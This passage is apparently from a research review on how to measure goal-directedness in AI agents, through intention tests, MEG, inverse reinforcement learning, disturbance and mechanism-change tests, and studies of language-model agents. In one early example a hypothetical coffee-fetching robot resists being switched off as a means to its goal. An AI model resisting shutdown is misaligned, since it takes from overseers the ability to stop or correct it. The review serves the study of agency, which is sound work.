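A related test looks for what an agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines this roughly as follows. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good as the one it chose. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car too. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew that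 the fire would destroy it.

This test distinguishes side effects from everything else, but it deliberately doesn't distinguish means from ends. Ward and colleagues' other example is a robot that fetches coffee. On the way, it gets coffee beans, operates the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off. By their definition it intends all of these, because it could skip any step that was going to happen anyway. Comparing the two tests on the robot shows how they complement each other. (The noise is an added example of a side effect.)

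| Outcome | Would guaranteeing it make some of the robot's work unnecessary? | Would the robot still adapt to changes in how to bring it about if it had no further effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from the grinder | No | No |
| Having coffee beans | Yes | No |
| Delivering the coffee | Yes | Yes |

Both tests assume that the agent responds well to the change. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's beliefs and utility, provided that the agent is optimal under all the relevant interventions and adapts only to gain utility. A robot that hasn't yet learned that beans no longer lead to coffee will keep fetching beans and may seem to want them for their own sake.

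### Why a means can score at least as high as its end

An experimenter can calculate MEG for several target variables and compare the scores. Each target's score is the highest that any utility function of that target can achieve. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that this comparison can't identify an end when the targets also include a complete set of the means to it.

Let D be the system's decisions, T the target, and S a set of variables that *screens off* T from D. This means that once we know S, learning what the system decided tells us nothing more about T. Their theorem is that

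MEG for T ≤ MEG for S.

The proof is short. Take any utility function over T, and define the utility of each state of S as the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it:

U_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) · U_T(t).

Because S screens off T, the probabilities P(t | s) are the same whatever policy the system follows. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T. A system that wanted T and one that wanted the corresponding states of S would rank all policies the same way, so any prediction we could make from a goal about T, we could also make from a goal about S.

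In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, an agent that is goal-directed about next week's state must also be goal-directed about tomorrow's, if tomorrow's state screens off next week's. An experimenter can therefore test tomorrow's state instead of waiting a week, but a high score doesn't show whether the agent cares about tomorrow's state for its own sake.

The theorem applies to the mouse if the cheese is always on the right, because the mouse's position then screens off whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 both for getting the cheese and for being on the right, so we can't tell from the score which one it wants. If the cheese is equally often on either side and the mouse always finds it, the mouse's position no longer screens off the result, because the result also depends on where the cheese is. A goal about the mouse's position alone now scores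 zero, while getting the cheese still scores 0.69. The theorem applies again if we use the positions of the mouse and the cheese together as the target.

A means can even score higher than the real end. Suppose a hungry mouse can take one of three corridors, and the left and middle ones have equally good cheese. It always takes the left one out of habit. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese can at best give each of these two corridors a probability of one half, which scores log(1/2) − log(1/3) ≈ 0.41. The hypothesis that it wants to be in the left corridor predicts its choice perfectly and scores log 3 ≈ 1.10. An experimenter who always chose the target with the highest score would wrongly conclude that the mouse wanted to be on the left.

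More observations in the same environment can't distinguish the two goals. But U_S contains the probabilities P(t | s), so the two goals can lead to different behavior when those probabilities change. If someone moves all the cheese to the right corridor, a mouse that wants cheese should learn to go right, while one that wants to be on the left should keep going left.

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from behaviour, have found the same limitation. Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that observers generally cannot identify an agent's reward function from its behaviour in one fixed environment. But if an experimenter can choose how the agent's actions change the state of the environment, a small number of experiments is enough to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows.

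Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. Their result covers agents that trade some reward for more randomness in their choices. Changing how much the agent discounts future rewards can have the same effect as changing the environment.

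These results require an agent that adapts. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes observing several experts with the same goal in different environments, or one expert who adapts as its environment changes. After such a change, a frozen policy may not be the best way to achieve anything, so if we treat it as an expert's policy, we could infer the wrong goal. To find out what its training was selecting for, we would have to retrain it in the changed environment.

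The difference between means and ends can matter a great deal when helping an agent get what it wants. Marklund and colleagues imagine an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, worth 0 points per step. From there it can move to an intermediate state, worth −1 point per step, and then to a final state with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state.

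Suppose the final reward is 100 points and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or almost 1 point per step. Suppose somebody then notices that people try to reach the intermediate state and mistakenly gives it a reward of 5 points. A machine that maximises this reward will stay there permanently, because staying earns 5 points per step and completing the cycle earns only about 1. Under the true reward, it loses a point at every step, which is the worst possible result.

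Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly confusing a state's reward with the future rewards it leads to can have this result, if the final reward is large enough and hard enough to reach. They also show that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can cause this confusion, because it treats choices people make for the sake of the future as if they depended only on immediate rewards. Their theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and it is easy to linger in a valuable but unpleasant state on the way.

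### Variables missing from the model

An experimenter can't separate a means from its end if the end isn't in the model. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out a utility but includes its direct causes, their algorithm will identify those causes as utilities. If the model of the mouse on the ice omits the cheese, it contains only the mouse's choice and its position. The mouse still adapts when the ice changes, and the model includes no effects of the position that the experimenter could cut off. The algorithm therefore identifies the position as a utility, as if the mouse wanted to be on a particular side for its own sake. Similarly, if the model leaves out a decision, the algorithm identifies the decision's direct effects as decisions.

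The experimenter may still notice that the model is missing a variable. If someone moves the cheese, the mouse will learn to go the other way, although nothing in the model has changed. But if the cheese always stays on the same side, the model will predict the mouse's choices well.

The amount of detail in the model can also affect whose goal the experimenter finds. In the actor-critic example, the detailed model contained two agents, neither of which aimed for the reward itself, while the simpler one contained a single agent that did. Suppose a change in the environment makes the best action the worst one. The actor will keep choosing that action if the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed, but if the critic can learn, its new predictions will change the actor's policy.

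If we leave out the critic, its predictions and the two utilities that depend on them, we see only that the chosen action changes when the rewards do. We can still predict from this simpler model that the whole system, while it is learning, will tend to influence its environment in ways that increase the reward. We need the detailed model to work out what happens if the critic stops learning.

### Agency relative to a frame

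Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like these. They start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They claim that each part requires the observer to make a choice, and call the four choices together a *reference frame*:

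- **The boundary.** A stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the environment. A learning program can include the whole of a neural network or only its last few layers.
- **The source of action.** Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who say themselves that what counts as a decision depends on the variables in the model.
- **The goal.** We can describe any system as having a goal. A rock might have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock, so we need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
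- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different actions in different situations is adaptive if any change of action counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof. Their examples show that people can reach different verdicts by making different choices, but their claim that these choices are arbitrary seems too strong. "Agent A wants the pill" and "agent A follows the floor" describe the same behaviour in the mazes it trained in, but only the second predicted what happened when the researchers moved the pill. The rock's supposed goal predicts only what we would already expect from a rock. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a good way to choose between frames, but they leave the question open.

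A verdict can also depend on a frame and still be correct. Kenton and colleagues' thermometer is a decision in one model and a utility in another, and they say this is not a contradiction. The thermometer's mechanism is the way a factory turns blueprints into thermometers when the model includes the blueprint, whereas without the blueprint it is which thermometers the factory produces. Changing one of these is a different experiment from changing the other, so it isn't surprising that the results differ.

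The result of Orseau and colleagues' test is explicitly relative to the observer, since it is that observer's subjective probability. Two observers who start with the same hypotheses and probabilities will still get the same answer from the same behaviour.

The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, but it is still useful to measure. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. There are no such general rules for agency, though Jørgensen and colleagues' conditions for replacing a detailed model with a simpler one serve this purpose in some cases. Without general rules, two researchers who disagree about a system's goal may first have to find out whether they have modelled the same variables.

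Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they accept the measures as practical tools. They ask researchers to state their modelling assumptions prominently and to use each measure only where those assumptions are appropriate. For agent B, researchers would report that it goes to the pill on either type of floor in a T-shaped maze with working controls, and that nobody has tested whether it would still go to a pill that brought no reward.

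## Applying the criteria to large networks

The agents in the T-shaped maze had two arms to choose from and two cues to follow, so Déletang and colleagues could change each cue separately. A language model that writes software or runs errands online has far more choices, and nobody can list everything it might be pursuing. The disturbance test still takes few resources, but it becomes hard to choose what to disturb, while the mechanism-change test can take too many resources to run.

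### The cost of each test

The disturbance test takes perhaps a few dozen runs per variable, including some in which the system is blocked from sensing that variable. Blocking is particularly easy when the system reads a text description of its surroundings, because the experimenter can delete the words about the variable.

The difficulty is choosing which variable to test. Powers counted 16 variables that a person could control in a setup with only four cursors and a handle. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model that OpenAI released in 2025, uses 2,880 numbers at each layer to represent each token (a word or part of a word). An experimenter could test these numbers one at a time, but a network can easily spread a single quantity over many of them. The numbers form about 4.1 million pairs, and there is no limit to how many weighted sums of them an experimenter could test.

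The algorithm in Kenton and colleagues also needs a list of variables, but its main problem is the number of experiments. To check whether one variable affects another, it may have to try every combination of values of all the others. For the mouse on the ice, there were six variables and 30 ordered pairs. If every variable has two values, the other four have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so there are at most 480 comparisons. With ten object-level variables and their ten mechanisms, there are 20 × 19 = 380 pairs and 2¹⁸ combinations for each, which makes

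380 × 262,144 ≈ 100 million comparisons.

Many of the comparisons share an experiment, so about 10.5 million different interventions would cover them all. But the experimenter has to repeat each intervention many times to estimate the probabilities. The algorithm can move on to the next pair as soon as it finds an effect, but it must try every combination to rule one out.

Kenton and colleagues say that faster algorithms could replace the one they use. Their object-level variables never form a cycle, so a standard method for graphs without cycles would work for those variables. A more efficient method for cyclic graphs could handle the mechanisms. However, the faster algorithms usually need stronger assumptions.

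Merging variables would save even more. Using three object-level variables instead of ten would bring the total back to 480. However, Kenton and colleagues warn that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithm finds any agents. Everitt expects that merging variables wouldn't usually hide an agent, although it could change how many agents there seem to be, as it did in the actor-critic example. He says he has no results on this yet.

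The experiments are numerous, and some require much more computation than others. Suppose one of the ten object-level variables is the decision of a trained network. To find out what its policy responds to, the experimenter has to vary the other nine mechanisms, which have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. If the policy is frozen after training, each combination requires a new training run. This is feasible for a small network in a simulated maze, but not for a large language model.

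A model that adapts from context takes much less work to test, because the experimenter may only have to describe the change or show the model some results. Suppose a language model can move a marker up or down, and its goal is to get the marker to a target. The experimenter tells the model how the moves work and whether the target is usually at the top or the bottom. The model then has to choose a move without seeing where the target is this time.

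| What the moves do | Best move if the target is usually at the top | Best move if it is usually at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally | Up | Down |
| Work in reverse | Down | Up |
| Go either way at random | No difference | No difference |

The experiment takes 300 runs, 50 for each of the six combinations. If the model's choices depend on what its moves do to the marker, it should switch between "up" and "down" in the first two rows but not in the last. A model that still chose "up" in the last row when the target was usually at the top would be responding to the target for some other reason, perhaps habit.

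The experiment would be worth repeating without the explanation, so that the model has to learn how the moves work from the results of earlier rounds. A model given the explanation might pass just by treating it as an instruction. In both versions the model's weights never change, so we have to count how it acts in each round as its policy.

MEG is computationally demanding in a different way. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm starts with an initial value for the competence parameter β. It then uses *soft value iteration*, which works backwards from the last decision and gives every action in every state a value that allows for later mistakes. These values determine the behaviour predicted at that level of competence. If the real policy earns more utility than the predicted behaviour, the algorithm raises β and repeats the calculation.

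For a single decision this is easy. The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At β = 0 the expected behaviour is random and has an average utility of 0, so we increase β until the expected utility is also 0.6, at β = log 2.

The 40 squares of CliffWorld are also manageable, but a language model's state includes all the text it has read and written so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, so an experimenter would have to estimate the values from samples. If the utility function is also unknown, the result is only an approximate lower bound on the score. MacDermott and colleagues say the calculation may well be intractable in large environments.

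They also say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text wouldn't be very informative, because the text consists of the model's own actions. The experimenter has to choose something outside the text, such as whether a program runs or a customer gets a refund, and be able to run other policies to see how they affect it.

### Why existing logs are not a shortcut

Kenton and colleagues assume that the experimenter can intervene, and leave it to future work to find out when observation alone is enough. Their work therefore doesn't show when the large logs that companies keep of their models' behavior could be used to find causal links without running experiments.

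Many methods for finding causes in logs assume *faithfulness*, which means that if one variable affects another, the two will be statistically related. A good control system violates this assumption. Suppose the outdoor temperature varies with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and a thermometer with a random error of half a degree logs the indoor temperature. The correlation between the outdoor temperature and the logged indoor temperature then depends on how well the heating works.

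| Heating system | Effect of one degree of weather on the room | Correlation between the weather and the logged temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 1 degree | More than 0.99 |
| Thermostat with a loop gain of 9 | 0.1 degrees | 0.71 |
| Thermostat with a loop gain of 99 | 0.01 degrees | 0.10 |
| Integral thermostat, once the room has settled | None | 0 |

The weather has the same direct effect on the room in every row. But a program that looked for correlations would probably miss that effect in the last two rows, where the control is best. It would find a very strong relation between the weather and the heater's output, and might infer that the heater responds to the weather directly, leaving out the controlled variable. Kennaway's simulated controller showed the same pattern.

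Logs of a capable language model could be misleading in the same way. If a model always finds the file it needs, its success doesn't depend on where the file is. The file's location would seem from the logs not to matter, even though a model that always looked in the same folder would usually fail.

A log can sometimes capture a disturbance's effect before the controller corrects it. The room with the integral thermostat takes several hours to recover from a sudden cold spell, and a log that included those hours would show that the weather affects the room. But if the weather changed slowly enough for the thermostat to keep up, the log would show no drop in temperature.

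Logs also rarely contain the changes that the mechanism-change test needs. If a model's actions have the same effects in every record, the logs can't show whether the model would act differently if those effects changed. The effects may change when a company updates its software, but the company may also update the model, its instructions or its tasks at about the same time. An experimenter can separate the influence of these changes by making only one of them.

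### Language models stacking blocks

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fully used their abilities. The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements had random errors of about 10%.

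The researchers first tested the model on each part of the task separately, for example by asking it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every part equally well there. The score is

(actual result − result of random choices) / (result its abilities allow − result of random choices).

With four blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. If a model measures well enough to find the two tallest every time but its towers average 16.5 centimetres, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall on average as its measurements allow.

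Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. They all took fewer measurements when they needed the heights for a larger task than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the highest scores, seemed to fall slightly short of their abilities in the two tasks that required measuring, but the difference was too small for the researchers to be sure.

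To check whether long conversations made the models less accurate, the researchers led the three Gemini models through the parts of the task one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain most of the difference. The researchers ran the models in March and April 2025, and newer models may well behave differently.

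Like MEG, this score uses random behaviour as a baseline, but it is not one of the measures we have compared so far. The experimenter doesn't have to find out what the model is pursuing, because the goal is in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues say they measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal it has been given, not any goals it may have acquired in training.

Two of their tasks come closer to the other tests. In one, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added irrelevant passages from Wikipedia to 20% of its updates. In the other, a tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the researchers recorded how much of it the model rebuilt. This measures recovery from perturbation, like taking down the builders' wall in Flint's example.

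The random actions are disturbances, but the researchers didn't calculate what would have happened if the model had ignored them, so we can't tell how much it compensated. The random actions also make the model's actions less reliable, as the ice did for the mouse. But a model that occasionally has to undo a mistake should still aim for the same towers, so we wouldn't expect this change to reveal much about whether its policy adapts.

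The score could still help with the other tests by separating lack of ability from lack of effort. If a model fails to oppose a disturbance, the experimenter could ask it to make the correction as a separate task. If it succeeds when asked but doesn't make the correction during the test, it probably isn't controlling the variable. If it fails the separate task too, the test is inconclusive.

### Moving objects in a simulated household

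In *MAP*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a disturbance that is easier to interpret. They worked with ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent uses text commands to open cupboards, pick up objects and carry out chores. At a random moment during each chore, they moved the object the agent needed.

They compared three versions of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking: the original, one they trained on about 2,000 examples of experts completing tasks, and one they trained on about 2,000 examples of a stronger model exploring its surroundings before acting.

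| Version | Success normally | Success when the object moved | Average number of steps after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 45.6% | 11.2 |
| Trained on expert solutions | 78.2% | 64.8% | 13.0 |
| Trained to explore first | 87.1% | 79.5% | 7.3 |

When the object was moved, the original model lost about 22% of its successes, the version trained on expert solutions lost 17%, and the version trained to explore lost 9%. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that exploring helps a model understand causes instead of memorising sequences of actions.

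Their experiment resembles the disturbance test because they moved an object without changing the effects of the agent's actions. To complete the test, we would need to know how often an agent that ignored the move would have succeeded. If such an agent would always have failed, the version trained to explore opposed more than 90% of the disturbance. But moving a cup makes little difference to an agent that doesn't yet know where the cup is, or one that has already used it. The researchers could easily find that success rate by recording an agent's commands in an undisturbed run and repeating them after moving the object.

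They do report how often each version went to another location after the move: 62.8% of runs for the original, 69.0% for the version trained on expert solutions and 80.9% for the one trained to explore. This is a rather loose measure of whether the agent noticed, because many chores require going to another location anyway.

Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 25 simple computer games that came without rules or stated goals. When the model explored each game in a separate stage before playing it, it completed at least one level in 22 games, compared with six without that stage. This suggests that a language model can learn from context what its actions do, as the mechanism-change test requires. But the researchers didn't change the rules of a game the model had already learned. To turn this into a mechanism-change test, they could swap two of the controls and check whether the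 model's choices changed accordingly.

### Moving the goal and removing the door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model could see the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. All of its moves were the best available in grids without interior walls, but only 66.6% were in mazes without loops.

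The researchers then turned the grids on their side, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This resembles the experiment in which Déletang and colleagues moved the pill to the other arm. The model changed its route when the goal moved, as it would have to to cancel the disturbance, but the researchers didn't hide the goal to check that the model was responding to it.

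The researchers came closer to a mechanism change in a test with a key and a door. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model needed a key to open it. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model fetched the key in only 17% of runs. Like the example of coffee beans that no longer led to coffee, this tests whether the model pursues the key for its own sake.

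The result suggests that the key was mostly a means to an end. It doesn't show that the model adapted to a new mechanism, because removing the door also changed the grid given to the model. A fixed rule such as "fetch the key if there is a door" would give the same result. To rule this out, the researchers could leave the door where it was, tell the model that it now opens without a key, and see whether the model still fetches the key.

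The model also sometimes fetched a useless key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. When the door was missing, 75% of the model's few wrong moves took it closer to the key. We might expect about half by chance, since every step on a grid goes either closer to the key or further away. But in another grid, with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

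### Looking for goals in activations

Researchers can also intervene inside a network. An early example, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), examined a network trained by reinforcement learning to guide a simulated mouse to a target in a maze. The researchers found eleven channels, or groups of activations, that tracked where the target was. They could make the mouse more likely to go to a square of their choice by editing the activations in these channels or replacing them with activations from another run.

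This is like shining a lamp on the thermostat's sensor. The maze stays the same but the signal changes, and the experimenter checks whether the system responds to the signal. The intervention therefore resembles the sensing step of the disturbance test. It isn't a mechanism-change test, because the network's policy was frozen and its moves had the same effects as before.

The lamp had a large effect on the room, but editing the channels gave the researchers only partial control over the mouse. The mouse always started in the bottom left corner, and it was harder to direct to squares further from the path to the top right. The researchers concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context, and represented them in more than one place. An experimenter who blocked a single representation might therefore see the behaviour continue and wrongly conclude that the representation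 had nothing to do with the goal.

Arghal and colleagues looked for similar representations in GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a small separate network, called a *probe*, to predict what was in each square of the grid from the language model's activations. It identified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids, where this probe did best, a simpler probe limited to weighted sums of the activations identified only 39%. The activations contained little detail about the walls, but the first probe usually placed the goal and the agent within two squares of their true positions.

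The researchers then treated the decoded grid as the model's belief about its surroundings. If the decoded grid places the goal one square too far left, a move that looks like a mistake might be sensible. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

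One reason for caution is that two of the four moves in an open grid usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a decoded grid with the goal in the wrong place will make some mistakes look correct by chance. Overall, the decoded grid also predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid. About 82.5% of the moves were best on the decoded grid, compared with 87% on the real one. The decoded grid did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but more positions also make any move easier to explain.

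More importantly, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues tested for this by *activation patching*, which replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another, in this case a run on a grid with the agent or the goal in a different square. Patching a single layer at the tokens they had used for the probe didn't change the model's choice of move. The choice changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the last token before the move.

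Patching every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, which we already know changes its moves. The experiment therefore doesn't identify an internal signal that plays the same role as the thermostat's sensor. The researchers call their patching experiments preliminary and say they have not yet established the causal links. The evidence from the much smaller maze network is better, because changing a few of its channels changed where the mouse went.

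In principle, one could apply Kenton and colleagues' algorithms inside a network, with the activations as object-level variables and the weights that produce them as mechanisms. In a frozen network, changing some weights doesn't affect the others, so there would be no arrows between mechanisms and no terminal edges, and the algorithms wouldn't find any agents. They might find some during training, when each part of the network adapts to the rest, but the experimenter would have to continue training after every change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG with utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states, but their experiments use only the squares of CliffWorld.

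### Do these methods work only in toy examples?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the existing methods don't extend to complicated real situations. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, define MEG using *causal influence diagrams*, which mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities. Rajcic and Søgaard say that these diagrams fail "beyond toy examples", partly because people and AI systems respond to one another and partly because goals are hard to specify exactly.

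The language-model studies can't settle this, because none of them tried to draw such a diagram of everything the model might want. Instead, they gave the model a goal and tested how it pursued that goal. This worked with a network of 20 billion parameters, so size alone is not an obstacle. But the environments were grids, blocks and a household with a short list of commands. None of the experiments included a second agent with its own goals, so Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about rival mice remains unanswered.

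Their criticism applies less to the disturbance test, which they don't discuss. The experimenter only needs to predict what one disturbance would do to one variable, which doesn't require a complete model of the environment or of the agent's other goals. Liu and colleagues could move a cup in the household without modelling the rest of the household. In a real office, where other people also move things, the predicted effect would be less certain, but the experimenter could estimate it by repeating the test many times.

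Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that anyone can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each to perform one of two simple tasks. A probe trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal.

This is a good reason not to expect a goal to look the same in every network, but the experiment doesn't show that goals are undetectable. A network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 does the same thing as one that multiplies it by −3 and then by −2. A probe that considers each weight separately will find little in common between them, but the product of the weights is 6 in both. The probes for GPT-OSS-20B partly avoid this problem because they read the activations of a single network with fixed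 weights.

Finding the goal's position in a model's activations has a different limitation. It does not show that the model is trying to get there, because the prompt included the position and any model that had read the grid carefully might represent it.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse may learn to look for cheese while recognising it only as something yellow, so we might find a signal for yellow in its brain but none for cheese. An experiment on the environment is more useful here. We could put the cheese in one place and a yellow sponge in another, just as Déletang and colleagues separated the pill from the floor.

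They propose putting AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observing how the systems' behaviour develops under different conditions, without assuming what their goals are. This could also suggest candidate variables for the disturbance test, which is short of them. If a simulation changes many things and one variable hardly moves, the system may be controlling it, or the changes may not affect it. The experimenter can find out which by disturbing that variable directly.
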